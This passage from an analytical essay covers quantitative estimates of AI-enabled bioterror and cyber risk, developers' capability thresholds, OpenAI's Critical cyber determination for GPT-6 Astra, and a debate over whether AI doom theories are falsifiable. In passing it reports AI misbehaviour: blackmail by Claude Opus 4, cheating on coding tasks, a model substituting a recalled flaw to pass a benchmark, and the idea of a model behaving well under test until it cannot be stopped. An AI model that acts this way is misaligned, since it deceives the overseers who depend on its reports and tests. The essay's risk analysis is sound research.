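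Righetti's totals come from 100,000 simulations, each of which draws a value for every quantity from its range and multiplies the values together. Multiplying the rounded central values in his report doesn't give the same totals. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own estimates, but in the full report those are the reviewers' medians.

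In the chain formula, these figures make P(C|X) about 1.0% a year and P(C|not-X) 0.15%. Someone with 40% credence that AI systems have crossed both thresholds should put the annual probability at 0.4 × 1.0% + 0.6 × 0.15%, or about 0.5%. If she learned for certain that they had, her estimate would only double, although the capability multiplies the risk by about seven. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices gives her no reason to go above 40%, but Righetti's trial would test people with more scientific training.

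The two ranges for the annual probability overlap a great deal, but the same unknowns widen both, as with the test of unknown difficulty. For example, Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 10% to 40% in both columns. Not knowing this chance more precisely makes each total uncertain by a factor of four, but the chance cancels in their ratio.

### How much of the increase the trial measures

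Most of Righetti's sevenfold increase depends on judgements that neither trial would test. A laboratory trial of STEM graduates would measure only their success rate. He also assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates and raise the rate among people without STEM degrees tenfold. He assumes that STEM graduates and people without STEM degrees would become twice as likely to try because they would know their chances had improved. On his rounded central values, changing only the STEM graduates' success rate would raise the annual probability about threefold.

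Righetti's own simulations support the same conclusion. If the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who try rises, even to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000, because each added attempt is also more likely to succeed. Righetti warns that leaving out such interactions could seriously understate the risk, and that they will be hard to measure.

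The same capability can also affect expected deaths and the probability of an epidemic very differently. In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps people identify viruses that could cause a large epidemic. This raises the annual probability only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would be four times as deadly. The added capability would seem minor to someone who asks only whether an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people, but would matter far more to someone whose hypothesis concerns tens of millions of deaths.

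Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Their group medians were close to Righetti's, though somewhat lower for the annual probability. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and numbers before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been. Individual answers varied widely, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, the median answers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Each later step in the estimate added uncertainty that testing an AI model could not have removed.

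Events are unlikely to correct the estimates soon. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is about 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.15%, and about 90% if it is 1.05%. A decade without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

Righetti also deliberately limits his scenario, leaving out states, larger groups, accidents and weapons that do not spread from person to person. He says his result may be better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable. Someone whose hypothesis is "AI causes a biological catastrophe" therefore has to add her own figures for everything he left out, just as the separate route added 3 points. If she counts only events with at least a million deaths, she also has to lower his probabilities, because they include every epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

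### SaferAI's six steps

Righetti's inputs are results from randomised trials, which take months and apply only to the AI models that the participants used. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, built its method around benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators can score any new model cheaply. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do but never measure the risk itself. Their method has six steps:

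1. Choose scenarios. The researchers sort possible attacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep a small set that history and expert advice suggest matter most.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success breaks down further into the stages of an attack.
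3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who don't use AI, from past incidents and published statistics.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each quantity, such as a benchmark whose tasks resemble that stage of the attack.
5. Ask experts what value each quantity would take if the attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for annual damage.

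In the fifth step, the experts answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The result is a table or curve that gives a risk estimate for a new model's score.

The third step relies on specialists to catch bad estimates. To test this, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test involved only one reviewer and a deliberately false number may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

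An invented example shows how one benchmark result can change an estimate of annual damage. Suppose an attack has four stages, and attackers without AI succeed at each stage half the time if they succeeded at the earlier ones. The attack then succeeds 6.25% of the time. If AI raises the success rate at one stage to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.5% of the time, a fifth more often. If AI raises the rate to 60% at all four stages, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time, roughly double the rate without AI. If the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack stay the same, annual damage rises in the same proportions.

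A limit like 1/P(X) applies here too. If attackers already complete a stage 85% of the time, perfect AI help at that stage can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. To reduce its experts' workload, SaferAI didn't ask them about stages with success rates of 85% or higher. A benchmark can improve the estimate most at the stages where attackers now fail most often.

Estimators also have to ask for each stage's success rate given success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed 90% of the time at each of three stages, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at every stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The true overall rate is 36.5%, because the groups that get through the first stage are mostly skilled. Those that reach the second stage succeed there 82% of the time, and those that reach the third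 succeed 89% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89. An expert who answers each question about a typical attacker, forgetting that weaker ones have mostly dropped out, will therefore estimate a much lower chance of success than the true one.

### The Cybench elicitation study

In March 2025, SaferAI tried the fifth step on a single stage of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a criminal group attacks one of the largest American companies. Experts estimated the probability that the group successfully creates and deploys malicious software, assuming it has completed the earlier stages. Forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% without AI.

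The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles taken from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to imagine that each in turn was the hardest a model could reliably solve. The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model able to solve the hardest puzzles, their estimates were between 40% and 65%.

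Only seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. The other five had worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same puzzles. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, with many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

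On the second-hardest puzzle, the three experts from Group A gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two from Group B each gave 33%. If everything else in the scenario stayed the same, a rise from 25% to 33% would multiply the expected damage by about 1.3, and a rise to 60% would multiply it by 2.4. The experts disagreed about whether puzzles of this kind show what a model could do for a criminal, not about the score itself, so a different score would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzle benchmarks wouldn't help and recommended tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

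During the workshop, the experts asked about details the scenario was missing: how well the company was defended, how much time the criminals had, and how good they were at using language models. Some also asked whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time. Although the scenario covered only a single stage of one kind of attack against one kind of company, it was still too vague for five people to be sure they were estimating the same thing.

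The figures are rough for other reasons too. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including discussion, and always saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. Some said afterwards that they felt pushed to give a higher number each time.

### Nine cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to nine complete scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to intelligence services that steal state secrets. Each is a Bayesian network, in which the benchmark score feeds into the stages of the attack and the stages feed into annual damage. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities for its stages:

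P(success) = P(stage 1|score) × P(stage 2|stage 1 succeeded, score) × …

The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best models of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that solves every task. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The risk models assume that attackers can use all of the AI model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a version without them.

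The late-2025 AI models raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the one with fraudulent emails. A model that solved every task raised it further. None of the four main quantities stood out as the source of the increase. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. A benchmark for technical skill alone could therefore miss part of the effect.

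Human experts produced the AI estimates for only one scenario, an extortion attack on a small company, which required about 50 estimates from each of nine cybersecurity experts. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist then checked for implausible values. On the extortion scenario, which the model also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the model's.

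The two scenarios in which damage fell, espionage by an intelligence service and extortion of a large company, are further reason for caution. The language model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time might hinder a skilled attacker. But its estimates also had narrower ranges than those the researchers had used for attackers without AI, which by itself lowered the average damage. Part of the apparent benefit to defenders may therefore come from how the language model expressed its uncertainty. Its risk estimates were also sometimes lower for an AI model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when that model can solve the easier ones too.

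The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They present the results as illustrations of what such risk models could show, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The direction of the effect in most scenarios is more credible than its size, because the direction doesn't depend on whether the human experts or the language model had the right scale.

The method also can't immediately use a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, because its mapping from scores to risk covers only the capabilities its builders asked experts about in advance. Someone would have to go back to the experts and ask what success on that range implies for each stage of each attack. They would also have to go back once AI models solve every task in a benchmark, because further progress would no longer change the estimated risk.

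### What the structure gains

Both projects set out in advance what a test result would imply. Righetti's risk model converts a 10-point rise in a laboratory trial into a specific annual probability, so a reader who thinks that figure is too high can look for the input she rejects. She might reject only the assumption that better odds would lead twice as many people to try, and an interactive version lets her change that number and see the new result. If someone says only that the trial made her "much more worried", readers have no input to correct.

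For cyberattacks, outcomes can also expose errors in a risk model. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If annual losses then barely change, the researchers know that something is wrong and can look for the cause. Such checks are possible because cyberattacks are common, but good data are hard to get. Victims often keep attacks quiet, attackers rarely publish their failures, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* relied partly on figures that were several years old.

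The main weakness of both projects is that they rely on judgement for most of the inputs that should be measured. Righetti had good data on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly past epidemics were, but not on how many people would try. SaferAI had benchmark scores, but asked people or a language model to interpret them. The formulas don't make these judgements more accurate, so a total with two significant digits can easily look better founded than the weakest number in the product.

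SaferAI's nine scenarios are also a worse guide to catastrophe than to ordinary cybercrime. Most cyberattacks resemble earlier ones, so nine well-chosen scenarios can represent a large share of them, but a catastrophe may well come from an attack with no precedent. SaferAI also measured all harm in dollars, so its totals combine many small frauds with a few very large disasters. A rise in expected losses from fraudulent emails is good evidence that AI helps criminals, but it is hardly evidence about whether AI will bring down a country's power grid.

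### Estimating the steps or the total

It is also doubtful that dividing a risk into steps gives a more accurate total than asking experts for the total directly. An expert who estimates annual damage can allow for anything she knows about, including how people will react to the attacks. More criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and as losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and the easy targets will run out. A fixed product of separately estimated quantities leaves out these reactions, which could matter more than any of the stages it includes.

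Murray and colleagues concede much of this in the methodology paper. They say that smaller questions are easier to answer, match narrow benchmarks better, and show which stage of an attack drives the risk. But explicit steps will always miss some ways an attack could succeed that an expert's overall judgement might have included. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each imagine a different method of attack, so the product of their answers can correspond to an attack that none of them had in mind. The researchers therefore stop dividing a stage when there are good data on its outcome but not on the details inside it.

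They also describe a coarser alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies just three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. The estimates go into bands that each cover a wide range of odds. The method is nearly the chain formula again, and its bands may be as precise as the evidence allows for a new kind of threat. But a modest test result will often leave the estimate in the same band.

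Righetti's review provides a small test of whether combining estimates for each step gives a similar result to estimating the total risk directly. After the reviewers had estimated every quantity in his risk model, they saw the product and could replace it with an overall judgement. Several did, but he found that the model was on the whole a good approximation to their final answers. These answers weren't independent of the model, because the reviewers had just worked through its steps. A better test would ask one group of experts to estimate the steps and another to estimate the total. SaferAI had not run such a comparison when it published its risk models.

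In the review, the six experts' median annual probability of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% when AI crossed the two thresholds, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These are medians of separate answers, so the difference does not mean that any expert was inconsistent. But someone with only the totals could not tell whether the experts expected AI-assisted attacks to be less deadly or whether the difference came from how medians combine.

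The two approaches can be combined. Experts' overall estimates can supply the level of risk, including the reactions that a chain of steps leaves out. The chain can then be used to estimate the proportional change after a test result, since many errors in the other quantities cancel in a ratio. Suppose experts put annual damage from some type of attack at $1 billion, and a new model then solves the second-hardest Cybench puzzle. If attackers and defenders otherwise behaved as before, Group B's estimate would raise the figure to about $1.3 billion and Group A's to as much as $2.4 billion.

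## What published capability thresholds specify

Developers usually act on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of capability that trigger a requirement for further safeguards, rather than on a probability of catastrophe. A threshold takes the place of X, the capability, in the chain formula. Most published thresholds specify the actor and the task fairly precisely but are vague about how much the model has to help.

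### The wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

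Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. *CB Threat Models* reproduces the wording of CB-1. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table includes its first level for cyberattacks, as of September 2025.

| Threshold | What the wording fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic technical background; known threats; a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
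| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert who develops a novel threat, or a model with tools that completes the whole production cycle alone | What counts as "highly dangerous" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automated attacks from start to finish, or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Which targets are "reasonably hardened" and which flaws "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Working exploits for unknown flaws without human intervention, or new attack strategies from a high-level goal | "Many", "hardened", "critical" and "novel" |
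| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | "Significantly help" and "serious potential"; no baseline |
| Google DeepMind, cyber level 1 | High-impact cyberattacks | How much uplift is enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Whether a trial raises or lowers someone's credence in "meaningful" uplift can depend on how large an uplift they count as meaningful. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices were about 1.7 times as likely under a 1.4-fold uplift as under no uplift, but about 10 times as likely under no uplift as under a threefold uplift. Suppose two people each start with even odds between no uplift and the smallest uplift they consider meaningful. The trial raises the credence in meaningful uplift to about 63% for the person who sets that minimum at 1.4-fold, but lowers it to about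 9% for the person who sets it at threefold. The trial's control group also had the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021.

Putting a number in a threshold's definition helps, though less than one might expect. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's first cyber level required a model to cut the cost or resources of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, which an uplift trial could measure almost directly. The September version replaced this with additional expected harm, which is closer to what matters but also depends on the number of attackers and the damage they do. Anthropic's threshold for AI research mentioned AI doubling the rate of progress, but readers still found it unclear, and Anthropic published a clearer definition in April 2026.

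CB-2 is also difficult to test because nobody can run a trial in which people make a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both judgements may be right, but a reader can't tell from the word "significant" which side of the threshold the model is on.

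### From a definition to a test score

OpenAI connects its definitions to tests through "indicative thresholds", scores it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. These thresholds are much more precise than the definitions. For the High level in biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on four question sets. Its adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would otherwise look less capable than it is.

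| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The tacit-knowledge result is weak evidence, because Astra passed only after OpenAI credited it with about 16 of the 60 answers even though it had declined to give them in full. A less capable model that refused as often could have passed too. OpenAI also suspects that this set and the one on unpublished protocols no longer distinguish well between models.

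Relating these scores to the definition is harder. Three of the indicative thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the experts' most common answer, but the definition concerns what novices can make. OpenAI connects the two with the hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It concedes that further laboratory trials may change the conclusion. The scores are therefore evidence for or against the High level only for someone who accepts that a model good at troubleshooting questions is also good at guiding a novice.

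For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra fell short on all four, with a best score of 0.45 on the coronavirus task against an indicative threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three new tasks, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A slightly lower threshold would not have changed the finding on the coronavirus task, but it could have on the fourth task, which concerns packaging viral shells for gene delivery and where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

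### How Astra became Critical

In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied much less on preset scores. It had its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work for days at a time on widely used, hardened software, including browsers. The model found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control over them, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had not reached the Critical level, but added that the finding applied to the conditions tested and that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

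The determination for GPT-6 Astra took less than a month:

- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It cited evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, without giving any scores. It tightened security at once and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.
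- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned the Critical level. It cited a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, and better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on a private version with 20 more recent flaws. It also cited attacks on a browser and an operating system that Astra had completed using flaws nobody knew about.
- On 3 September, OpenAI published the system card, with details of the attacks and the results of outside testers.

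The perfect score is the weakest part of this evidence. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated the score.

The attacks on real software are much better evidence. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer it. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections on a build that turned out to lack some of the public release's security features, then another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public release. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours. A model without the ability could hardly have produced these exploits by luck, so the false-alarm rate for "Astra can exploit a hardened browser" is close to zero.

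The Critical level requires "many" hardened critical systems, though, and OpenAI describes success against two. If it tried only those two, and they were typical, Astra's true success rate against such systems could be as low as 22%, by the same 95% bound as for a handful of test runs. That rate may still be enough if "many" means a large number, since 22% of several hundred systems is a lot, but it falls well short if "many" means most. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI counted its own browser and operating system as hardened, so the two findings conflict only if both organisations mean the same thing by "hardened".

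OpenAI did not publish in advance a result that would have kept Astra below Critical. The record of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that finding flaws and gaining partial control, without a complete exploit, would have done so. Results between that and what Astra did could have been classified either way. For example, if Astra had broken only the browser build with missing protections, the definition would not have determined whether that counted. OpenAI had also retired the evaluation it used to rule out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models did not face quite the same test.

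This is partly by design. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Framework contains hardly anything about the evaluations themselves. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and high recall (the detection rate), but the Framework sets no figure for either.

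The evidence for the determination is still strong. A person who doubted in July that any model could break a current browser unaided should have dropped that doubt in September. But to update her credence in a cyber catastrophe, she has to supply P(C|X) herself, because OpenAI publishes no probability for any of the three catastrophic scenarios it names, with or without a Critical model. Those scenarios are a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions.

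### Proposals to make the assumptions explicit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model the risk from those scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But the estimate may be qualitative, such as "moderate". A test result can raise or lower that label only if the developer has also decided what would make the risk "high".

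In December 2025, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a given harm that they would accept. SaferAI builds quantitative risk models, so its criteria favour companies that do the same. Still, the missing tolerances are a gap, because without a stated tolerance nobody can tell whether a risk estimate of 1% is a reason to stop.

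Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they made the more modest demand that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. The main ones are that the threat models cover the important dangers, that the test tasks are good proxies for the real ones, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability. These are auxiliary assumptions in Sober's sense, and a developer can state them without assigning any probabilities.

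OpenAI already does part of this in its biology tests by stating its hypothesis about laboratory skill, though it has not yet justified that hypothesis. For the Critical cyber level, the equivalent hypothesis to state would be that one browser and one operating system can represent "many" critical systems.

The stricter second half of the proposal would require developers to halt if they could not justify their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of them. A regulator who adopted both halves would therefore stop much of frontier development, whatever the tests showed. The first half is useful on its own, because readers can then see which claim to check when a result surprises them.

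### Thresholds as triggers for precautions

Loose thresholds make more sense if they are meant to trigger precautions rather than to measure anyone's credence. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds as commitments to put certain safeguards in place if a model passes a certain level of capability. Such a commitment can work with a vague condition, provided the developer acts when in doubt. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic did so in 2025, when it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 while unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. It also reports that Anthropic later took protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2, although it had judged that CB-2 had not been crossed.

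OpenAI's announcement of 7 August is the best example. The company had no firm finding and published no scores, but it restricted Astra more than three weeks before it settled the question. A precise definition would have added little, and debate over how many systems count as "many" might have caused delay. A narrow definition also encourages developers to train or test around it, and it misses unforeseen dangers.

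The defence depends on how a developer resolves doubt. The same loose wording that let OpenAI act early would let a company under commercial pressure conclude that help is not yet "meaningful", and outsiders could not show that it was wrong. If a developer assigns a level whenever it can't rule the level out, the label alone is also weak evidence that the model has the capability. The browser exploit gives readers a better reason to revise a credence than the "Critical" label does.

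### When a rough credence settles the decision

Someone who has to choose a safeguard also needs less precision than someone who wants an exact credence. A fully effective safeguard pays if

credence in the harm × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard

If the harm a safeguard averts is 50 times as large as the safeguard's burden, the safeguard is worth adopting at any credence above 1/50, or 2%. The person whose credence went from 5% to a range of roughly 6% to 19% after a test, because she knew the likelihoods only as intervals, doesn't need a narrower range, since every value in it favours the safeguard. If her range were 1% to 5%, she could not tell whether to adopt the safeguard, and narrowing the range would be worth some effort.

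The same range can settle one decision and leave another open. With the harm still at 50:

| Cost of the safeguard | Pays above | Range of 6% to 19% | Range of 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8% | Pays | Pays |
| 1 | 2% | Pays | Unsettled |
| 5 | 10% | Unsettled | Does not pay |
| 10 | 20% | Does not pay | Does not pay |

Cheap safeguards such as extra monitoring are therefore easy to justify on vague evidence, while a long pause in development may need a much better estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If, to use invented figures, that monitoring cost $200 million and would prevent a $200 billion disaster, it would be worth the money at any credence above 0.1% that the disaster would otherwise happen. OpenAI would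 bear the cost but the public would get most of the benefit, so a company that counted only its own losses would require a higher credence.

Real safeguards are not fully effective, which also raises the credence needed to justify using one. A safeguard that costs 1 and prevents half of a harm of 50 is worth using if the credence is above 4%, and one that prevents a fifth of it is worth using above 10%. A range of 6% to 19% is enough to justify the safeguard only if it prevents at least a third of the harm. Past that point, she would learn more from testing the safeguard than from testing the model again. The credence in the rule must also be for the harm that the safeguard could prevent, through this model and while the safeguard is in place, rather than for an AI catastrophe this century.

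When the range straddles the line, she can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose the range is 1% to 5% and the safeguard costs 1. If the right credence is 1%, buying the safeguard wastes 0.5, because it averts an expected harm of only 0.5. If the right credence is 5%, not buying it leads to a net loss of 1.5. She should therefore buy it if she has no reason to favour either end of the range.

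The rule also shows which test results could change her decision. Her initial estimate of 5% was already above the 2% line, so she should have bought the safeguard before the test, and a pass could not have changed that. A failure would have lowered her estimate to between 0.7% and 4.0%, where the safeguard might no longer be worth its cost. For this decision, her evaluators should therefore focus on elicitation, which makes a failure more informative.

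## Hypotheses that predict no early warning

Some hypotheses about AI catastrophe predict that a dangerous system would behave well in every test until it was too strong for anyone to stop. Better elicitation reveals what a model can do, but it may not reveal what it would do once its developers could no longer correct it. If a model behaves perfectly, someone who holds such a hypothesis can say she expected that. Critics think this reply makes her view immune to evidence.

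### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring the charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote with Thiergart about the limits of evaluations.)

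Barnett and colleagues summarise the book as arguing that training methods like today's would give a superhuman AI preferences very different from ours, and that once it was stronger than humanity, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, rather than for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

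Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say these cases look just as a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and so fits a theory of human drives better. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a model plotting to kill everyone.

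Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly conversations little weight because developers trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison leaves out the training. If an employer dismissed everyone who didn't bring cookies, kind and unkind colleagues would both bring them, so the cookies would reveal little about who was kind. People would still be right to eat them because they have known many colleagues and very few poisoners, but nobody has that kind of experience with superhuman AI.

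The complaint about the theory's track record is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models existed. Barnett and colleagues say the two men anticipated neither these models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet have consistently said their theory was compatible with the new evidence.

### Predicting the outcome but not the route

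Defenders reply that people can often predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict which moves will beat him, but he can be nearly certain that he will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares use the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" for this kind of contrast in *Resources for Introduction*, a supplement to their book.

The chess prediction is easy because grandmasters have beaten beginners in many games, but there is no such record for people against smarter machines. The reply therefore shows that someone can reasonably be confident of an outcome without knowing the route, but not that Yudkowsky and Soares are right to be confident of this one. Lawfare's review of the book says they leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the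 first superhuman system.

A commenter called S.K., replying to the Mechanize essay, argues that nobody has caught a model attempting a takeover because no known model could take over or even survive without human help, so an attempt would gain it nothing. If that is right, we would almost certainly see no attempts whether or not the theory is true, so their absence is hardly evidence either way. S.K. also points to behaviour that is hard to call human, such as GPT-4o's fixation on spirals.

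One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that the case for AI risk has to be partly logical, because the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers do produce it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Another objected to crediting Yudkowsky and Soares's theory with failures that engineers already knew about. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Anyone who knew such examples would have expected later models to cheat too, so the cheating on Yudkowsky and Soares's list hardly favours their theory over a more optimistic one.

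### One theory or two

Part of the dispute is about what "falsifiable" means. In the usual sense, a single theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, an eruption would refute the claim that a volcano will never erupt again, but the claim that it will erupt again some day is unfalsifiable because no quiet period, however long, contradicts it.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky call two theories "falsifiable" relative to each other if people expect to see something that would change the odds between them. This is close to Sober's view that people always test a hypothesis against a rival. Suppose the person who expects an eruption thinks there is a 1% chance of one each year. A quiet century then has a probability of about 0.37 if she is right and 1 if the volcano is extinct. Seeing one would cut the odds that she is right by nearly two-thirds, though it would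 refute neither hypothesis.

If a pessimist and an optimist about AI expect the same events over the next two years, those events won't help decide between their views, and the optimist can't fault only the pessimist for the lack of testable predictions. One defender of the pessimistic view gives the example of a dog in a burning room. Suppose someone says the fire will grow and kill the dog. She makes many predictions that can be tested against those of a person who expects the fire to go out, but if the other person expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive, their predictions don't differ until the end.

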